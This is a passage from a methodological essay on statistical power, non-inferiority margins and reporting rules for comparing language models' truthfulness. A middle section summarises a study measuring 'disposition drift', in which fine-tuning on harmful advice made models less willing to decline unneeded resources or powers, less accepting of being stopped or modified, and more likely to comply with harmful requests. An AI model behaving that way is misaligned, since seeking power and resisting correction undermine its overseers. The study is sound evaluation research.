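With a margin of 2 pp, three intervals for the change lead to different conclusions:

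- From −1.1 to +1.7 pp, a typical result with 4,700 questions. The new version is non-inferior, and also equivalent within 2 pp.
- From −3.0 to +3.8 pp, a typical result with 817 questions. The change isn't significant, but the developer can't claim non-inferiority because the true loss could be 3 pp.
- From −1.6 to −0.2 pp, which takes about 18,800 questions. The new version is less truthful, but the loss is smaller than the margin, so it is still non-inferior.

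The last combination occurs in practice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect whether cheaper methods of running a model reduce its accuracy. One compressed Llama model lost 0.79 pp across several tests, with a p-value of about 0.00002. That implies an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 pp for the loss, so the model is almost certainly worse, but by less than 2 pp. A non-significant result from their test can't support a claim that accuracy was preserved, because the null hypothesis is that the accuracies are equal.

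*Stateful CARS* (2026) is an example of an inconclusive result reported honestly. It compared two ways of running AI agents on 15 tasks, with a non-inferiority margin of 10 points. The average difference over six versions of the experiment was almost exactly zero, but four of the six failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were too wide. The paper concludes that 15 tasks are too few and doesn't claim that the methods perform equally well.

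### How many questions a margin requires

The sample-size formula still applies if the margin replaces the change to detect. With a paired variance of 0.24 and a margin of 2 pp, a developer needs about 4,700 questions for 80% power and about 6,300 for 90%. An equivalence test with the same 95% interval needs about 6,300 questions for 80% power, because chance can push the result past either limit.

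With only 817 questions, a developer who wants 80% power cannot plan for a margin smaller than 4.8 percentage points. For the company whose chatbot answers 500,000 factual questions a month, a drop in truthfulness of that size could mean 24,000 more false answers a month.

These figures assume no true change. If the new version has really lost 1 pp, the distance to the 2 pp margin is 1 pp, and 80% power requires about 18,800 questions. If it has gained 1 pp, about 2,100 are enough.

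A compressed copy usually agrees with the original more often than two separate models do. Kübler and colleagues put the typical share of discordant questions at about 10%, which lowers the number of questions needed for a 2 pp margin to about 2,000. They also suggest dropping questions on which the two variants are unlikely to differ, and cut one large test almost in half this way. A developer who does this has to adjust the margin, because if the dropped half contains no discordant questions, a loss of 2 pp on the full test becomes a loss of 4 pp on the remaining half.

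### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem because researchers often can't ethically give patients a placebo, and instead compare a new drug with an established one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two steps for setting the margin. The first is to estimate how much better the established drug is than a placebo, which limits how large the margin can be. The second is to decide how much of that benefit it would be acceptable for patients to lose.

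The clot-dissolving drug reteplase is one of the FDA's examples. Its predecessor, streptokinase, had reduced deaths after heart attacks by 2.6 pp, and the lower end of the interval was 2.1 pp. The FDA wanted the new drug to keep at least half of the benefit, so it set the margin at half of 2.1 pp, or 1.05 pp. A model developer could set a margin in the same way. If the current version of a model beat its predecessor by 10 pp, with an interval from 6 to 14 pp, a margin of 6 pp could allow the next version to lose the whole improvement, while a margin of 3 pp would keep at least half of it.

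The European Medicines Agency (EMA) doesn't consider such a fraction enough by itself. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that a large loss isn't acceptable just because the established drug is very effective. The agency wants planners to consider what the loss would mean for patients, and expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest clinically important difference. By that standard, a developer who would switch versions for a gain of 2 pp should set the margin below 2 pp.

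Margins from medicine don't transfer directly to truthfulness. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) lists trials with margins of 3.5 percentage points for blood clots or death, 8 for childhood pneumonia and 12 for control of HIV. The harm false answers cause is a better guide to the margin for truthfulness, as it is to the smallest change worth detecting.

The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has other advantages, such as being safer. The EMA rejects a wider margin based on advantages that are only assumed at the planning stage, and prefers to weigh them after the trial has demonstrated them. Developers usually know in advance how much money a smaller model will save, so they can consider the saving when they set the margin. An expected improvement in other abilities is a weaker reason for a wider margin, because it may not happen.

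Some AI researchers base the margin on noise. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a compressed model as lossless for practical purposes if its score stays within the original's run-to-run range. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses medicine's rule of preserving half the benefit, but widens the margin to two standard errors if that is larger. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also accepts a known noise level as a basis. This seems wrong for truthfulness, because random variation averages out over many users' questions while a real loss doesn't, and a margin based on noise widens as the test gets noisier. When a feasible trial can't rule out a loss that matters, the EMA warns against choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin" and would rather researchers admit that they can't show what they hoped to.

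Researchers also have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026) added a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were in, and so labels the analysis exploratory. Neither regulator accepts an unplanned claim of non-inferiority from a trial that failed to show superiority, but a developer who plans to test for non-inferiority first can then test for improvement without correcting for multiple tests. Reporting how much the conclusion depends on the margin also helps. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on 542 programming tasks and notes that its main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1.

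### Tests that can't detect a loss

Careless work helps a developer pass a non-inferiority test, though it usually makes an improvement harder to show, because anything that blurs the difference between two variants makes them look alike. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 shrinks a true loss of 2.3 pp to just under 2 pp. A developer who uses that grader should correct the estimate or tighten a 2 pp margin to 1.7 pp.

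A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after it was trained to satisfy users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the facts the model was given and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, but its multiple-choice answers suggested that it hadn't become nearly as confused about the truth as that drop would imply. A multiple-choice test might find such a model non-inferior even though its statements to users had become much less truthful.

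Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. To check it, the EMA prefers that trials include a placebo group, where ethics allow it, and confirm that the established drug works better than the placebo. Language model developers can easily run a similar check by including a variant known to be less truthful and seeing whether the test detects the difference.

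### Kaplan's test for changes in disposition

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combined this kind of check with a null test, which compares a model with itself. His study doesn't measure truthfulness. It has three sets of questions, which he calls batteries:

- self-interest, or whether the model declines resources and powers that its task doesn't require
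- oversight, or whether it accepts being stopped or modified
- harmful requests, or whether it refuses them

The first two batteries each have 30 questions, or stems, worded in six paraphrases. The third has 35 single questions. Every model answered everything twice, and another language model classified the replies. Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole stems, not single paraphrases.

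The null test compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero even if the classifier is biased. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 models and settings, which is the 5% expected by chance.

To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of answers with subtly harmful advice from 0 to 100%, and compared each model with a copy trained only on correct advice. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

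Qwen can reason before it answers, and that setting changed the results dramatically. The table shows the change in its share of acceptable answers on self-interest:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 pp | −4.7 pp |
| 50% | −0.9 pp | −15.0 pp |
| 75% | −1.2 pp | −30.4 pp |
| 90% | −8.7 pp | −36.1 pp |
| 100% | −12.1 pp | −42.9 pp |

Kaplan reports each null result as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the 75% model with reasoning on, the bound is 2.9 percentage points (pp), so the model would pass an equivalence test with a 3 pp margin. The same model with reasoning off was 30 pp worse. A claim of equivalence therefore applies only to the settings the developer tested, and users often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. In a separate experiment, a reasoning budget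 of 256 tokens (word fragments) reduced the change in the 75% model from 21 to 5 pp.

Kaplan is not certain why this happens. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because reasoning pushed all the models toward a perfect score, but this can't explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

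The smallest shift the study could detect with 80% power was about 3 percentage points (pp) for Qwen's self-interest with reasoning on. It was about 6.5 to 11 pp on the first two batteries for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, and 11 to 23 pp for harmful requests. The bounds can help readers avoid mistaking a nonsignificant result for evidence of no decline. With reasoning off, the 25% model's change of −4.7 pp wasn't significant, but its bound allowed for a drop of up to 9.2 pp, and the steady decline at higher shares suggests the change was real.

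The study has some weaknesses. Most of the fine-tuned models came from a single training run. Kaplan used 5 pp as a planning figure for a negligible change but didn't fix it as a margin before measuring. The results with reasoning on compare models run on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 pp between servers.

### What carries over to truthfulness

The paired comparisons, null test, resampling of stems and equivalence bounds don't depend on what the questions measure. Kaplan (2026) had already used most of them for a different purpose in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. That study rated answers on a seven-point scale and fixed an equivalence margin of 0.3 points in advance. It also included a comparison with a method that should leave the model's output unchanged, which exposed two software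 defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

A null test for truthfulness only requires running the old version twice on the same questions. Verdicts on individual questions can vary considerably between the two runs even when the scores barely change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. By running the old version again alongside the new one, evaluators also avoid mistaking a difference between servers for a change in the model.

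Because the null test compares two runs of one model, it doesn't show how the effect of an update varies from question to question. With the illustrative variances used earlier, the null difference on 817 questions has a standard error of 1.2 pp, compared with 1.7 pp for a real comparison. The null test also can't show whether the grader treats two different variants alike. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, but GPT-judge's biases differed even between two prompts for the same model.

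The sensitivity figures don't carry over to truthfulness tests either. Kaplan could detect shifts of 3 pp with 30 stems because the model nearly always gave the acceptable answer, which left little room for variation. Under the illustrative variances, a truthfulness test with a score near 60%, 30 questions, six paraphrases of each question and two answers to each paraphrase would have an MDE of about 14 pp. It would need many more questions, and its own variants with known losses of truthfulness.

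One of Kaplan's results makes it plausible that reasoning hides a loss of truthfulness in the same way, though nobody has shown this. On medical questions outside the training set, the 75% model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it. Kaplan's classifier judged whether the advice was harmful, not whether it was true, but harmful advice and false advice probably overlap a good deal. Until someone tests this directly, developers should check for non-inferiority with reasoning both on and off.

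### Losses in one subject

A model can pass a non-inferiority test overall and still become much less truthful about one subject. Suppose 500 of a test's 5,000 questions are medical, and a new version loses 12 pp on those but gains 1 pp on the rest. The overall change is −0.3 pp, with an interval of about −1.7 to +1.1 pp, so the version passes if the non-inferiority margin is 2 pp.

Both of Kaplan's studies found uneven losses like this. In a preliminary run of the disposition study, the fully harmful fine-tune lowered the overall score by only 2.6 pp, which wasn't significant, but made self-interest about 18 pp worse. When Kaplan measured self-interest again with new questions, the estimate fell to 12 pp, as one would expect after choosing a dimension for its large effect. In the quality study, storing a model's numbers at 3-bit precision lowered scores by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems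 but by 1.1 points on harder mathematics.

Testing each subject separately with a 2 pp margin requires about 4,700 questions per subject. Requiring every subject to pass doesn't call for a stricter false-positive rate, because one bad subject is enough to block the claim, but it does reduce power. If the model's truthfulness hasn't changed and each of ten subjects has an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 9,500 questions per subject. A more practical plan is to name in advance the few subjects where false answers would do the most harm, and give each its own margin and enough questions to test it.

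### Small losses that add up

Successive model updates can each pass a non-inferiority test while the total loss in truthfulness grows. Drug and device developers face the same risk when a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. The trade guide *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials for Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026) calls this biocreep.

Suppose every update lowers truthfulness by 1 pp and the margin is 2 pp. On a test of 20,000 questions, each update has about an 82% chance of passing when the developer compares it with the version just before it. After five updates, truthfulness has fallen by 5 pp. A larger test doesn't help, because it only makes the developer more certain that each loss is below the margin.

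The solution is to compare every new version with the same fixed reference version and apply the margin to the total loss since that version. In this example, the second update brings the total loss to 2 pp and has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and the third has almost no chance. The developer needs to keep the reference version, or at least save its answers so that the same grader can mark them alongside the new ones. The developer can move the reference forward after a genuine improvement to protect the gain, but doing this after a loss would let small losses accumulate again.

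## Setting a minimum sample size or detectable effect as a requirement

A developer can choose a fixed reference version, plan a large enough test and publish an interval that reflects the real uncertainty, but is not required to. A journal, a leaderboard, a government buyer or a regulator could require some of this. Kotawala points out that there is no agreed standard for what to publish alongside the difference between two models' scores, so these bodies would have little to build on.

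A body setting such requirements could set a minimum number of questions, cap the minimum detectable effect, require developers to report their precision without setting a threshold, or forbid claims of improvement when the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Each rule targets a different kind of bad claim, but a determined developer can get around any of them.

### A minimum number of questions

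A minimum number of questions is the easiest rule to enforce, because anyone can check it by counting. The obvious minimum is 1,000, which Miller recommends for new tests. It would exclude comparisons on 100 questions, where statistically significant gains are often much larger than the true gains.

A minimum sample size would also exclude some good tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with a center at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. Models typically got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. At the usual paired variance, the standard error of a difference on 600 questions is 2 pp, so a gap of 17 pp is far larger than chance could explain. A minimum of 1,000 questions would disqualify this comparison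 but allow a 1,000-question test that aims to detect a gain of 2 pp, even though detecting that gain takes about 4,700 questions.

The easiest way to cheat a minimum sample size is to add near-duplicates. A developer with 200 questions can write each in five wordings and report a 1,000-question test. With the illustrative variances used earlier, those 1,000 items give about as much precision as 500 independent questions, and the MDE is 6.1 pp instead of the 4.3 pp that 1,000 independent questions would give. If the wordings were as strongly clustered as the GSM-Symbolic problems, they would be equivalent to only about 250 independent questions. The rule should therefore count independent questions, so someone has to decide when two questions are too similar to count separately.

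A fixed minimum also discourages cleaning. SimpleQA Verified has exactly 1,000 questions, so finding one more faulty item would put it below the limit.

### A maximum MDE

A cap on the minimum detectable effect (MDE) takes the design of the test into account. For example, a regulator could require every comparison to have an MDE of at most 3 percentage points, at 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Pairing and extra wordings of each question make the cap easier to meet, while clusters of related questions make it harder.

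The cap is most useful where developers have a duty to look for losses, because it stops them from meeting that duty with a test too small to detect any. A cap of 3 pp would require about 2,100 independent questions at the usual paired variance. But no single cap suits every use. For the company whose chatbot answers 500,000 factual questions a month, a loss of 3 pp would mean 15,000 more false answers each month.

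Developers have to assume a variance before the test, and if they assume too low a value, the test will have too few questions. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the two variants' results can justify 1,300 questions. If the correlation turns out to be 0.5, the MDE is 3.8 pp, and the power to detect a change of 3 pp is only 60%. Recalculating the MDE from the measured variance after the test reveals the error. This avoids the fallacy of observed power because it doesn't use the measured difference.

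Padding a test with easy questions is harder to spot. Suppose a developer takes the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and adds another 817 that both variants always answer truthfully. The share of discordant questions halves and the number of questions doubles, so the MDE falls from 4.8 to 2.4 pp. But the test is no more sensitive, because a gain of 4 pp on the original questions becomes a gain of 2 pp on the whole set. The padding can be detected from the number of discordant questions, which would stay at about 196.

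### Compulsory reporting without a threshold

A rule could instead require developers to report the number of questions, the paired interval and the MDE, and leave readers to judge whether the test was good enough. This would take almost no extra work, since all three come from results developers already have. Kotawala's free package, llm-power, does the calculations.

For example, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on MedHELM, a collection of 35 benchmarks for medical tasks, and published an MDE for every benchmark. They applied the paired formula to each pair of models and averaged the results.

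The MDEs range from 0.7 pp on MedDialog, where a model summarizes doctor-patient conversations, to 9.2 pp on RaceBias, where it judges whether an answer contains racial bias. MedHallu, where a model decides whether an answer about a medical paper is factual or hallucinated, is the closest to a truthfulness test. Its MDE of 3.0 pp implies a standard error of about 1.1 pp, so a 2 pp lead between two typical models would not be significant.

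Few benchmarks come with this much information, but the table lists each MDE without the number of questions or the variance. An MDE of 3.0 pp could come from 2,100 questions with a variance of 0.24 or from 1,050 questions with a variance of 0.12, and a reader who suspects padding needs to know which. The formula also treats questions as independent.

Publishing an MDE doesn't ensure its correct use. Bedi and colleagues say that their MDE table supports the significance of the differences they found between models. The table can't do that alone, because significance depends on the size of each difference, which the table doesn't list. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that significance varies by benchmark.

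A 3 pp cap on the MDE would exclude 21 of the 35 benchmarks in their table. Most of those that passed would be writing tasks, which a panel of three language models scored on a graded scale. Graded scores often vary less than true-or-false ones, so their MDEs look smaller, but a point on such a scale isn't equivalent to a percentage point of truthfulness. A developer could exploit this by replacing true-or-false grading with ratings.

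### No claim of improvement if the interval includes zero

Under a ban on unsupported claims, the developer whose score rose from 60% to 63% on 817 questions could not have announced a more truthful model. Such a ban requires no minimum sample size and no guess about the variance. However, it would also prevent honest developers from claiming a real improvement that their test failed to detect.

The ban does little to prevent selective testing, since a developer who tries enough useless changes will probably find one that looks significant. Developers also still have a reason to run small tests, because the rare gains that pass look impressive. The rule therefore has to cover every variant and score the developer tried, and require wider intervals when there are several.

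Claims of no loss also need their own requirement. Requiring a non-inferiority test for them would make a separate cap on the minimum detectable effect largely unnecessary, since a small test will rarely pass.

Compulsory reporting combined with limits on claims seems the best basis for a general rule. A cap on the minimum detectable effect is worth adding when an outside body requires the test. A fixed minimum number of questions is useful mainly as a backstop.

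### What other sciences require

Medicine relies mostly on reporting guidelines. SPIRIT, for clinical trial protocols, and CONSORT, for published trials, ask researchers to explain how they determined the sample size and what they assumed, but neither sets a minimum number of patients.

Compliance with CONSORT has been uneven. In 2009 Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ* of 215 trials from leading medical journals. Only 5% gave no sample-size calculation, but 43% left out some of the figures needed to repeat it. 34% gave all the figures, calculated correctly and made accurate assumptions about the control group. Researchers can therefore satisfy a reporting rule with a calculation that readers can't repeat, though the review doesn't show how much worse reporting would have been without CONSORT.

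Psychology has a stricter option, the registered report. A journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect their data, and some journals require power of 90% or 95%. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles. The difference probably reflects less selective reporting in registered reports, but it may also reflect a tendency to use them for riskier hypotheses. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the power requirement.

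Since 2018, the American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register randomized trials, but a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the analysis in advance, is optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues examined nearly 16,000 test results from such trials. Registration alone did not reduce the signs that researchers had searched for significant results, but detailed pre-analysis plans did.

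For AI tests, this suggests that developers should commit to details before the test and that someone should check those details afterward. Checking is easier than in medicine because question-by-question results contain no patient data. A developer can give these results to an auditor even when the questions must stay secret.

### What AI standards ask for

Existing guidance calls for evaluators to report uncertainty but lets them decide how precise their results should be. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

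In a separate report on statistical models, NIST warns that common methods may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. It tested an alternative, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. This method can estimate both how hard each question is and how well each model performs. NIST found that it gave correct estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions and used the data more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. Requiring one formula for the interval would exclude such improvements, so it is better to specify what the interval has to cover.

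NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to balance power against cost when they choose the number of questions, and to use power analysis "where possible". NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The document also advises evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and to check language model graders against human judgments on a representative sample. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no guidance on what a developer may claim.

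Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on questions that don't count toward the reported score, and NAAIMES suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for that score. This can leave too few questions for adequate power. On TruthfulQA, it leaves 163 to 245 questions and an MDE of about 9 to 11 pp. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. An evaluator with a small test should therefore tune on as few questions as possible, or on another test.

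According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These standards don't specify a minimum sample size or detectable effect, but a regulator could reasonably argue that a gain measured on 100 questions isn't reproducible if another 100 would probably give a different result.

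The checklist for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, included a question about whether authors reported error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason, and the checklist had no question about power.

Reporting varies between companies. Microsoft reported both the number of questions and confidence intervals for its test of questions about office documents. FedScoop's account of DualChem gives the number of questions and two rounded scores but no interval. Readers can estimate an interval of about ±4 percentage points for each score, but only because they know the number of questions.

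### An illustrative rule

The following rule is only an illustration, and no standards body has proposed it. It covers public comparisons of two variants' average truthfulness:

1. Before the test, the developer names one primary score and states that the smallest change worth detecting is 3 pp.
2. Both variants answer the same questions, at least 500 of them independent. Near-duplicates count as one question.
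3. Every question has at least two wordings, unless users only ever see one.
4. Each variant answers every wording at least once, at the settings that users get.
5. If a language model grades the answers, people also grade both variants' answers to a random sample of questions, and the developer uses their verdicts to correct the estimate.
6. The MDE is at most 3 pp, calculated from the measured variance and allowing for clusters and the grading correction.
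7. The report gives the number of independent questions, both scores, how many questions each variant did better on, the paired 95% interval, the planned and recalculated MDEs, and every variant and score that the developer tried.

A developer may claim an improvement only if the interval, widened for multiple comparisons, lies entirely above zero. To claim that truthfulness hasn't fallen, they need an interval that lies entirely above −2 pp. If a test doesn't meet the limit in step 6, it can still support a claim of a large improvement, but the developer can't say it found no loss.

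The minimum of 500 questions is an extra safeguard alongside the 3 pp limit. With the illustrative variances, a test with fewer than about 520 questions would not meet that limit even with unlimited wordings. If a smaller test seems to meet it, the variance is probably unusually low and should be checked.

The next table applies the rule to tests the size of TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. It uses the same illustrative variances and assumes the questions are independent. Where a language model grades the answers, the table also assumes that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and that its mistakes on the two variants are independent.

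| Design | MDE | At most 3 pp? |
|---|---|---|
| 817 questions, one wording, no grading errors | 4.8 pp | No |
| 817 questions, two wordings, no grading errors | 3.8 pp | No |
| 817 questions, six wordings, no grading errors | 2.9 pp | Yes |
| 4,326 questions, two wordings, no grading errors | 1.6 pp | Yes |
| 4,326 questions, two wordings, language model grader, people check 100 questions | 7.2 pp | No |
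| 4,326 questions, two wordings, language model grader, people check 700 questions | 3.0 pp | Yes |

The smaller test can meet the limit only with six wordings of every question and almost perfect grading. If a language model graded the answers, people would have to check most of them as well. Even with perfect grading, the 2 pp margin is so narrow that if truthfulness hadn't changed, the test would have a less than 50% chance of supporting a claim of no loss.

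The larger test has plenty of questions, since its MDE would be only 1.9 pp even if related questions raised its variance by a third. Grading is harder, because checking 700 questions with two variants and two wordings requires 2,800 human verdicts. At two minutes each, that takes about 93 hours. MedHELM had far less human checking. Bedi and colleagues compared their panel of language models with clinicians on 56 answers. The panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. But the interval for the panel ran from 0.10 to 0.69, so the sample was too small to show that the panel agreed with clinicians any better than clinicians agreed with each other.

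In the retest of decoding methods, the rule would not have allowed a claim of improvement for self-critique, whose gain isn't significant after correcting for three comparisons.

### Objections

Expert questions are expensive. Raising DualChem from 600 to 2,100 questions would mean paying specialists to write and review another 1,500. A strict rule could leave only the richest developers able to make claims about difficult subjects. NAAIMES itself leaves open the question of what evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

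Developers can avoid some of the cost, because models' answers are cheap compared with expert time. Bedi and colleagues put the cost of running all 35 MedHELM benchmarks at no more than about $1,800 per model, at May 2025 prices. GPT-4o mini was the cheapest model to run, at $39 for its answers and $766 for the panel of language models that graded them. Developers can therefore afford extra wordings of existing questions even when they can't afford new questions. They can also share question banks, as long as the questions stay out of training data. If a test is still too small, developers can still publish its results under the rule, with a wide interval and a modest claim.

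A limit on average truthfulness also does not guard against rare but grave falsehoods. If a model recommended a fatal drug dose once in 10,000 answers, its average score would barely change. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, arguing that accuracy counts all failures equally. By the rule of three, showing that grave falsehoods occur less than once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 independent questions with no grave falsehood in any answer.

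This objection is correct, and whoever writes the rule should state that it covers only averages. Serious errors need a separate limit on their rate, test questions about situations where they are likely, and testers who try to provoke them. The targeted questions and the testers can find a dangerous answer that a random sample would miss, but they can't be used to estimate how often users will see it.

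Finally, a precise test can still measure the wrong thing. In the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, the answer options partly reveal which one is correct, and adding thousands of questions with the same flaw would only make the flawed score more precise. A size requirement could even make tests worse by shifting money from checking questions to writing more of them. The cleaned TruthfulQA set, with 476 questions, would fall below the minimum of 500.

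A developer in that position should write new questions rather than restore the faulty ones, and the rule should let them publish the cleaned result in the meantime. Reviewers should assess validity separately by reading the questions and comparing them with the claim, but their judgment can't make up for a lack of precision.
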